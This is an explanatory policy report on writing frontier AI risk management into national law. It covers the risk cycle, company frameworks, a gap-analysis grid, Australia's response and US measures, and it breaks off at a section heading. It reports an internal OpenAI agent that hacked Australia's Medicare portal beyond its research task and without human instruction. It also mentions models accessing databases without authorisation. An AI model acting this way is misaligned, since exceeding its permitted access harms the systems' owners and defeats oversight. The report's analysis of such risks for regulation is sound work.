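# Writing frontier AI risk management into national AI governance

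## What frontier AI risk management is and where national rules come in

Frontier AI risk management means finding out what severe harm the most capable AI models could cause, deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, and keeping the risk below that level. The companies that train these models began writing their own procedures for this in 2023, and at first only their own promises bound them to follow those procedures. Legislators have started to add legal obligations. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, surveys these state laws. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety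 framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Any other government that takes up the subject will also have to write procedures that companies designed for themselves into national law.

### Frontier models and severe risks

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to writing software, whereas an older "narrow" system did one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. The companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined frontier AI by comparison with other models, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), quoted from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) instead defines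 it as highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

A law that defines frontier models by comparison with other models stops covering a model once its rivals overtake it, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. A definition based on danger keeps that model in scope, but nobody knows whether a model meets the definition until someone has tested it. Legislators mostly avoid the problem by using proxies such as the amount of computation used in training or the developer's revenue.

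The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three severe risks that come up repeatedly. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The first risk is that models might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by supplying expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice do this. It is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds a novice back. The second risk is cyberattacks, because models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose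 AI in their operations. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, but their evidence stops in December 2025. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that risks that were once hypothetical had now been documented. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had accessed external databases without authorisation.

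This list is deliberately short. AI also produces discrimination, fraud and fake intimate images, but most developers handle those elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains the selection by four criteria. The model must add to the danger that existing tools pose. The harm must be very large, such as mass casualties or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one. And it must happen quickly or be irreversible, which makes it risky to wait and see. For comparison, the UK's National Risk Register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

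### The four parts of the cycle

Risk management is an old discipline with a settled vocabulary. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the methods of fields such as aviation and nuclear power for AI developers. Its cycle has four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Bengio and colleagues use the same four, with governance at the centre. This section uses an imaginary model that gets better at hacking with each version to show how the parts connect.

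The developer starts by identifying risks. Well before the final training run, it goes through the published catalogues of AI risks. It may drop a risk only where scientists agree that the risk is negligible or does not apply to the model, and it keeps the reasons on file. Cyberattack stays on the list. Once there is a model to test, staff and outsiders look for risks nobody has thought of yet by trying to misuse it with no fixed list of dangers in mind, which is called open-ended red-teaming. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts very long inputs. Even if it learned little dangerous biology in training, it may pick it up from the documents a user gives it. The developer then writes out, step by step, how an ability could lead to harm. For the hacking model, the steps might be that a criminal group gets hold of it, the group uses it to break into a large company,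 and the break-in causes enormous damage.

Analysis and evaluation begin with an acceptance criterion, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues call this a risk tolerance and would like developers to express it as a probability of harm of a given size per year, such as at most a 1% chance a year that the model causes $500 million of economic damage. Nobody can measure that probability in a laboratory, so the developer translates it into two kinds of measurable indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how hard the model is to steal or how often users get round its filters. An if-then rule links each pair of indicators. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench,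 a hacking benchmark, must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk within the tolerance.

Some invented arithmetic makes the link plainer. Suppose the developer's experts put the yearly chance that a capable criminal group gets unrestricted use of the model at 20%. They put the chance that such a group then breaks into a major company at 10%, and the chance that the break-in costs $500 million or more at 25%. The yearly risk is

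0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005,

or 0.5%, half the ceiling. Now a new version arrives that is far better at hacking, and the middle figure rises to 40%. The risk becomes 2%, twice the ceiling. The developer can do little about how much a break-in costs, so it has to push the first figure below 10% through tighter security and stricter vetting of users. Ceiling, ability and safeguards hang together in this way: fix any two and the third follows. If the developer cannot reach the level of safeguards that the sum calls for, Campos and colleagues hold that development must stop until it can.

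The percentages are uncertain. Campos and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to tie test scores to real-world probabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum says much the same. Nuclear engineers can often work from records of how frequently components fail, but AI developers mostly have qualitative judgements, and any numbers they have tend to come from asking experts. At least for now, a legislator should read a figure like "1% a year" as a way of making a developer's reasoning visible, not as a measurement.

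Treatment means putting the safeguards in place. For the hacking model, some safeguards control who can get at it, through isolated storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and programmes against insider theft. Others control what users can do with it, such as filters on requests and answers, and identity checks on customers. Past a certain level of ability, these are no longer enough. A developer whose model plainly could do great harm needs positive evidence that it won't, perhaps from examining the model's internal workings. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that gave strong assurance of this for large language models.

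Unlike an aircraft, which becomes dangerous when it flies, an AI model could escape control while its developer is still training it. The developer therefore keeps repeating the tests during training and after release. Testers have to push the model as hard as a determined attacker would, because a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe.

Governance determines who does what and who checks that they did it. One senior manager owns the hacking risk, and a chief risk officer, who owns no risks, advises and challenges that manager. The board oversees both. Auditors who report directly to the board test whether the procedures work, staff can report problems without retaliation, and the company discloses enough for outsiders to judge how it manages risk. These checks matter because a manager with a launch a week away and a competitor about to release has every reason to read a borderline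 test result generously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also argues for strong governance as a defence against competitive pressure gradually eroding safety practices.

### How company safety frameworks arose

Developers started from if-then commitments rather than from this cycle. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability tier, the company applies stated safeguards before it goes further. Developers took this approach because conventional procedures did not seem adequate to prepare for abilities that no model yet had. The Frontier Model Forum dates the first company safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR wrote a primer on such documents.

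In May 2024 the governments of the UK and South Korea secured an international commitment to a practice that a few companies had already adopted. The UK government listed sixteen signatories at the Seoul summit, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also promised to assign responsibility and resources for this work inside the company, and to report publicly on their progress unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

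Ministers at Seoul also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their examples of severe risk were a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. More organisations had joined the company commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

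This spread the practice quickly but was a weak way to hold anyone to it. The Seoul text contains no penalty, and it lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Signatories do make changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, and five of them date from 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, and a policy unchanged since 2023 would be worse, but the same freedom lets a company weaken its policy. Bengio and colleagues add that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, and they cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments.

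Safety standards can also slip in a subtler way. A developer can judge its model against a fixed historical standard, or it can judge only the *marginal* risk, meaning the risk the model adds to a world that already contains other models. If a rival already sells a model that hacks just as well, the new one adds almost no marginal risk, and the developer may release it. The next company can then make the same argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". It also gives the industry's reason for not simply holding to the fixed standard, which is that a company that does so loses ground to competitors with looser safeguards. That is a fairly good argument for a common rule that binds the competitors as well.

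### What the frameworks and the standards each lack

A legislator who finds company frameworks incomplete could also draw on international standards, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produce by consensus. ISO 31000 covers risk management in general, ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI, and ISO 14971 applies it to medical devices. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, by Ziosi and colleagues, compares such standards step by step with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds that the standards and the frameworks each have elements the other lacks.

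| Step | Stronger in the company frameworks | Stronger in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Capability tiers for each danger, with safeguards attached | Reasons for the criteria, and a link to likelihood and severity |
| Identification | A definite list of severe risks | A procedure for finding risks, including its blind spots |
| Analysis | Tests of the model itself; early warning signs that trigger deeper tests | Several methods side by side, ending in an estimate of the level of risk |
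| Evaluation | A direct link to decisions such as "stop development" or "do not release" | Comparison with the criteria before and after safeguards, with a record |
| Treatment | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | A plan for each safeguard, a check that it works, and a decision on the risk that remains |
| Governance | Incident reporting and testing by outsiders | Accountable top management, a separate oversight body, enough resources |

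The most serious gap on the company side is in the first row. A company may tie certain safeguards to a "high" level of hacking ability without stating how likely or how harmful an attack would be at that level. Readers cannot tell whether "high" means the same amount of danger for hacking as for biology, or whether two companies use the word in the same way. The standards have the opposite fault. ISO 31000 requires an organisation to set criteria but gives no guidance on how much hacking ability should cause concern. The AI standards predate general-purpose models, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

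Ziosi and colleagues compared published documents, and they say several times that companies may have internal practices that they do not publish. The frameworks they read are also 2025 editions. Their conclusion is still useful to someone drafting national rules, who can take the structure from the standards and the specifics from the companies. A follow-up paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), sorts the problems that remain unsolved into three groups: those where scientists do not yet agree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but companies have not done it properly. A legal duty can do most about the last group, but it cannot resolve the scientific questions in the first.

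### From a company's choice to a public duty

A government has seven main instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how firmly.

- A *statute* binds everyone within its scope, and only the legislature can change it.
- A *delegated rule* binds in the same way, but the regulator that makes it must stay within the power that a statute gives it.
- A *code of practice* gives one detailed way of meeting a statute's duties; a developer may choose another way if it can show that it complies.
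- A *technical standard* binds nobody until a statute, a rule or a contract refers to it.
- An *executive order* binds the government's own departments and reaches companies only through powers that the executive already has.
- *Guidance* binds nobody, though it shows companies how officials think.
- *Procurement terms* bind as a contract does, and only those who want to sell to the government.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is a code of practice in this sense. The 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was non-binding guidance. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), version 3.0 has a separate part on managing the risks of AI agents. An accord between a government and companies has less force than any of the seven. Six companies signed one at the White House in September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety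 commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

Integration means using these instruments to turn each step of the cycle from a company's choice into a duty that a public authority can check. The developer of the hacking model would have to write down the cyberattack scenario and show it to a regulator on request. It would have to state its acceptance criterion before seeing the test results, and have the matching safeguards working before anyone used the model. A particular person would have to answer for the decision to release it. The authority would need the right to see the results and people able to understand them, because otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's own assessment.

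Researchers disagree about how much of this the state should decide for itself. Singer and colleagues defend the approach of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which they call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify their claims. They argue that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and that a government that writes detailed rules too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for certainty leaves people exposed. They see a law that produces evidence as a way to avoid both problems. Campos and colleagues favor a larger role for the state. They think that regulators should, in principle, set the tolerable risk from AI through a democratic process, much as the aviation regulator, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure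 at less than one per billion flight hours.

The two positions overlap, because Campos and colleagues also admit that nobody can yet calculate AI risk the way engineers calculate the risk of an aircraft. A legislator who set a numerical risk limit today would be guessing. But verification alone shows only that a company stayed within the risk level it chose for itself, and the marginal-risk argument gives every company a reason to choose a higher level next time.

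## Finding what existing law leaves uncovered

Privacy, consumer, computer-crime and infrastructure laws already apply to AI companies in most countries. A legislator who drafts a new law without reading them will duplicate some duties and miss others. To avoid both mistakes, an analyst can do a gap analysis, checking whether existing law imposes a duty for each part of the risk management cycle at each stage of a model's life.

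### Building the grid

The grid's four rows cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Its four columns cover training, internal use, release, and the period after release. In each cell, the analyst asks who owes a duty, what evidence the duty produces, who checks that evidence, and what happens if the duty is breached.

A cell needs an answer to all four questions. If a law requires a developer to test its model but nobody else sees the results, it produces only a private document. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 falls short on the last question. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that the government can request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but that the Act has no fines or criminal penalties for companies.

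A country without a law on frontier AI will usually lack every part of a rule for the cell where treatment meets internal use. In the imaginary hacking model example, the developer's engineers run the model as an agent with an internet connection, months before any customer sees it. A complete rule would require the developer to restrict what the agent can reach. An auditor or regulator would check compliance by reading logs of the agent's network traffic, and a failure would lead to a fine or an order to stop.

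The list of laws and the cut-off date should be set before the analysis begins, because an analyst who adds laws along the way can always find one more that partly fits. A keyword search can turn up the right words in a provision that binds the wrong actor. An analyst can also mistake a rule they could not find or translate for one that does not exist. Prabhakar and colleagues separate the two in their method, because a missing rule calls for new law, while an unclear one calls for more research.

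### What four common kinds of law reach

Use-based AI rules set duties according to what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems this way and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it once it is on the market. These duties work for harms tied to a known purpose but do little about the hacking model, which has no single purpose. China's 2023 measures on generative AI have a similar limit. They bind companies that offer services to the public in mainland China but, Prabhakar and colleagues note, do not apply to internal research and use.

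Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure laws mostly place duties on potential victims. According to a summary by the vendor Shift Solutions, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires owners and operators of critical assets to keep a risk management programme that includes cyber risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* addresses boards and technical teams defending their own systems. It advises them to name an accountable executive and to tolerate short outages to patch faster. The advice is sensible, but it places no duty on the company whose model carries out the attack. An Australian campaign submission, *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, asked the government to close part of this gap by explicitly including AI systems and models in the definition of a critical data asset.

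Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take care at every stage. But a claim normally requires that someone has supplied the product and that it has caused damage, and the evidence emerges only once there is a dispute. Negligence law can sometimes hold a company liable when its unreleased model damages other people's systems, but it too applies only after the event. Neither helps much with a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

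Voluntary guidance, by contrast, is broad but not binding. For example, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A developer that followed it closely would do something in nearly every cell.

The grid below shows roughly how well these laws cover severe risks in a country with no frontier AI statute. "Partial" means that someone has a duty, but it covers only some harms or falls on someone other than the developer.

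| | Training | Internal use | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Empty | Empty | Partial: regulated uses | Partial: infrastructure owners study threats to themselves |
| Analysis and evaluation | Empty | Empty | Partial: tests for the intended purpose | Partial: monitoring of regulated uses |
| Treatment | Partial: general security duties | Partial: general security duties | Partial: controls on regulated uses | Partial: victims' defences, liability |
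| Governance | Empty | Empty | Partial: records and human oversight | Partial: victims report breaches |

All six empty cells are in the first two columns. Rules on uses cannot fill them, because such rules apply only where there is a purpose and usually a deployer and a person affected. During training there may be only a developer and a model, and models increasingly act as agents on the internet at this stage. Before any release, someone could steal the model's weights, an insider could misuse the model, or the model could go beyond its task and break into another system.

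### A scheme for scoring whole countries

A legislator may also want to know how other countries compare. Prabhakar and colleagues propose a scoring scheme for this, with policy information up to 15 August 2026. An evaluator collects everything a national government has officially adopted, from statutes to budgets, and scores it under five categories:

- risk governance and safety
- effectiveness and feasibility
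- comprehensiveness and scope
- user rights, protection and agency
- socioeconomic impact and innovation

The categories contain 25 criteria, such as independent auditing, enforceability and coverage of the AI lifecycle, and each criterion has sub-criteria. Each sub-criterion gets a score from 1 to 5, with a citation to the provision behind it. A 1 means a defined search found nothing. A 2 means the policy mentions the issue without a specific commitment, and a 3 means it has a concrete but incomplete provision. A 4 requires clear provisions, and a 5 requires detailed provisions that specify who does what and how.

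The total is an average of averages. Sub-criteria make up a criterion, criteria make up a category, and the five categories make up the total, with equal weights at each level. Independent auditing, as one of five criteria in one of five categories, therefore carries

1/5 × 1/5 = 4%

of the total. A country with no auditing rule at all, which scores 1 where it could have scored 5, loses only 0.16 points. A country that scores 1 on the entire safety category and 4 on everything else still reaches

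0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4,

which is above the middle of the scale. Prabhakar and colleagues anticipate this and tell readers to begin with the category scores.

Prabhakar and colleagues have barely tested the scheme. They checked the criteria against official documents from the EU and seven countries, not including Australia. They then scored three jurisdictions on a single sub-criterion, legal force, counting only the main AI-specific instrument in each. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each got a 5, and Singapore's governance framework got a 2. These scores were predictable, since the first two are statutes and the third is guidance. They have not yet scored any country in full or measured how often two evaluators agree. They also concede that the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, although averaging the scores treats the steps as equal.

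Two features of the scheme matter particularly for frontier AI. First, it excludes state and provincial law unless the evaluator declares otherwise, so a default score for the United States would ignore the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Second, the lifecycle that Prabhakar and colleagues describe runs from research and design to decommissioning, with no separate stage for internal use. The scheme scores only the text of documents, so a well-drafted law that nobody enforces can score highly. It is more useful for reading laws systematically than for ranking them, and it cannot replace the grid.

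### Australia before the breach

Australia makes a good test of the grid, because in 2026 a real incident fell into the empty cells.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but the government later dropped the proposal. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the consultation found existing laws inadequate and that the government gave almost no explanation for its decision. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) restated that established laws would instead "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

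Australia's existing technology-neutral laws include the Australian Consumer Law, the Privacy Act and work health and safety duties (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). From 10 December 2026, privacy law also requires organisations to disclose when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). This rule is typical in that it governs how a program is used. None of these laws specifically requires a developer to assess, contain or report on a model it has not released.

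On 15 July 2026 the Australian government set up an office to design and legislate a national AI standard. *Office of AI*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes copyright protection for Australian creators and mandatory requirements for large data centres, including energy and water standards. In a speech that month the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said that Australia's new AI Safety Institute was already testing the most powerful models. He urged action on AI systems' unintended behaviour while it was still confined to the lab. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website weeks earlier, but the government did not yet know about it.

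### The Medicare portal incident

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

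PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for an official review, dated 24 September, confirm that a non-public OpenAI model caused the incident during an internet research task. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it happened during training. Whether the incident is classed as training or internal use, no customer was involved.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the team had documented it. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

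The empty cells account for much of this. No specific Australian rule required OpenAI to assess what an unreleased agent might do online, to limit what it could reach, or to tell the government promptly when the agent broke in. Duties to report a cyberattack usually fall on the victim, and Services Australia did not know it had been attacked. It is less clear whether criminal law applies, because hacking offences generally depend on a person's intent, and White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes the agent as acting without human instruction. PM&C asked the review whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient.

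PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that agencies' procedures for malicious cyberattacks, though good and well tested, were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. One of its 18 recommendations was that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the recommendations also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which might avoid the problem of intent. The government accepted all 18, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no new duty by themselves.

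### The six duties of November 2026

On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. There is no bill yet, only summaries of the duties. Mills, writing for a small trade outlet, lists all six. White's report for the privacy association IAPP, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, matches the first five.

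| Announced duty | Rows it could fill | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls across development and deployment | Treatment | Whether the controls must restrict the developer's own agents |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment | Which risks count, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Submit models to independent evaluation | Analysis and evaluation | Whether this happens before internal use or only before release |
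| Notify the government rapidly of significant incidents | Governance | Whether incidents abroad count, and when the clock starts |
| Publish safety and security frameworks | Governance | Whether a company must follow what it publishes |
| Update practices as standards evolve | All four | Who sets the standards, and how often |

As a design, this covers all four of the analyst's questions. The duties fall on frontier developers, whose frameworks, evaluations and incident notices provide the evidence. The regulator checks compliance with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, and a breach can bring what the government calls "significant" penalties. The words "across development and deployment" matter most because they extend the duties to the two columns that other laws leave empty.

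In the June incident, a strict notification rule would have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have helped in the weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently had not noticed the breach, unless the security duty also required the company to monitor its agents as they ran. An independent evaluation just before release would have come too late. Whether the six duties would have prevented the breach therefore depends on two points the announcement does not settle: whether security controls cover a developer's own agents, and whether evaluation starts before internal use.

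None of the published summaries mentions a named manager who answers for the risk, board oversight, or protection for staff who speak up, so the governance row is only partly filled. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards will apply to frontier companies operating in Australia. That seems to include OpenAI, but it is unclear whether Australian duties would cover an agent that the company trains and runs in another country. Mills adds that the government has not settled the thresholds or the penalties. According to Neely, the government intends to legislate in early 2027, though EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that it has set no date for introducing the bill.

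### Whether to regulate models or uses

Many people think that a country should regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. They argue that harm depends on context. The same model can draft a harmless school newsletter or a phishing email, so a rule on the model imposes costs on harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Regulators in finance, health and competition know their fields, and technology-neutral laws do not go out of date with each new model. The UK follows this approach, with existing regulators applying five common principles within their own mandates. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* described a similar approach, in which every organisation that develops or uses AI is responsible for identifying and responding to harms, and the government adds targeted laws where needed.

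The Medicare incident can even support this view. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact on government systems minor, though he also called the delay and the unauthorised access "completely unacceptable". The portal had a flaw that a human attacker could presumably have exploited too, and better cybersecurity would have stopped both. OpenAI found the breach in its own review and disclosed it, although no frontier AI law required it to. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described stronger controls.

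The main reply is that the developer is best placed to see the risk and act on it. Services Australia could fix only its own portal, while OpenAI could restrain the agent on every website it visited, and nobody else knew the agent existed. PM&C likewise says that developers have the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities and behaviour. Voluntary disclosure also depends on a company's willingness to search old records and admit what it finds, and a company in a worse financial or legal position might do neither. Some harms are also too large or too fast to leave to a law that applies only afterwards.

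Fraser's account of the abandoned guardrails is weaker evidence than it seems that AI models need rules of their own. As Fraser describes them, the guardrails would have imposed fairness, accountability and transparency obligations in high-impact settings across the economy. If existing law was inadequate in those settings, it was failing at what its defenders say it does well, but that does not show that the models themselves need separate rules.

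The reply is convincing for training and internal use, because a law on uses has almost nothing to enforce at those stages. It is weaker after release, where the setting often does determine the harm and a sector regulator may understand it better than an AI regulator would. The reply also doesn't prove that a country needs a new statute, since a legislature could instead extend its computer-crime or critical infrastructure law to unreleased models. One breach that did little damage is good evidence for duties to contain agents and report incidents, but much weaker evidence for requiring every frontier model to pass an independent evaluation. A government that wants that requirement has to justify it by the larger harms that have not happened yet.

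## Choosing the legal instrument

Australia has announced six duties but has no bill, so its drafters still have to decide how much to put in the statute and who will write the rest. They could turn the duty to "identify and manage serious risks" into one sentence of an Act, a long set of regulations, or a requirement to publish a policy. This choice will determine who can change the duty later and what a regulator would have to prove in court. Governments have tried five approaches so far.

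| Route | Legal force | Who writes the detail | How fast it can change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and voluntary accord (US federal government) | The order binds departments; no court can enforce the accord | Officials and the companies | Days or weeks | A company declines, or a new president revokes the order |
| Transparency statute (California, New York, Illinois) | Developers must publish a framework and follow it | Mostly each developer | Frameworks at any time; the statute in a legislative session | A company sets itself a low or vague standard |
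| General AI act with a code of practice (EU) | The act binds; the code is optional | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Code in about a year; the act in several | The code dates, or a company outside it disputes what the act demands |
| Government framework or technical standard (China, UK) | None until another instrument refers to it | Public bodies and standards committees | Frameworks yearly; formal standards over years | Nobody has to follow it |
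| Framework act with detail set by decree (South Korea) | The act and the decree both bind | The government | Months | The decree narrows the duty until it catches almost nobody |

### The US order and the White House accord

The main attraction of an executive order is speed, since a president can sign one in an afternoon. Donald Trump signed the current US order on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) traces the earlier draft partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly.

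Much of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the defence of computer systems, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. It directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

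Cameron describes the 30 days as coming before wider release, which is slightly imprecise. The period is counted back from the day the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later. The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offers two days complies with the arrangement.

A developer that offers nothing for the voluntary check breaks no rule. The order states that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it creates no right enforceable in court. Officials may still have more power in practice than the order gives them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that a pending Senate bill to license models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers treat the check as something close to a permit, decided by a secret test and with no right of appeal.

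Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI bound companies because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The accord came on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign. The text is two pages long and describes four layers of control:

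- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

This resembles the governance part of the risk management cycle fairly closely, and it covers training, which most existing law does not. But it creates no regulatory requirement. Its text acknowledges that governments may eventually codify the measures, while Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly.

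A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is following up on the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

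*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six signatories accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors are therefore hired up to a month before the standards they would audit against exist. Each company writes its own standards, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

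Still, the government went from a two-page text to a list of tasks with dates in less than ten weeks, and legislatures rarely work that fast. This voluntary route suits a government that needs something in place while it drafts a law. It is a poor substitute for the law because the companies most likely to cause trouble are free not to sign.

### Transparency statutes in three US states

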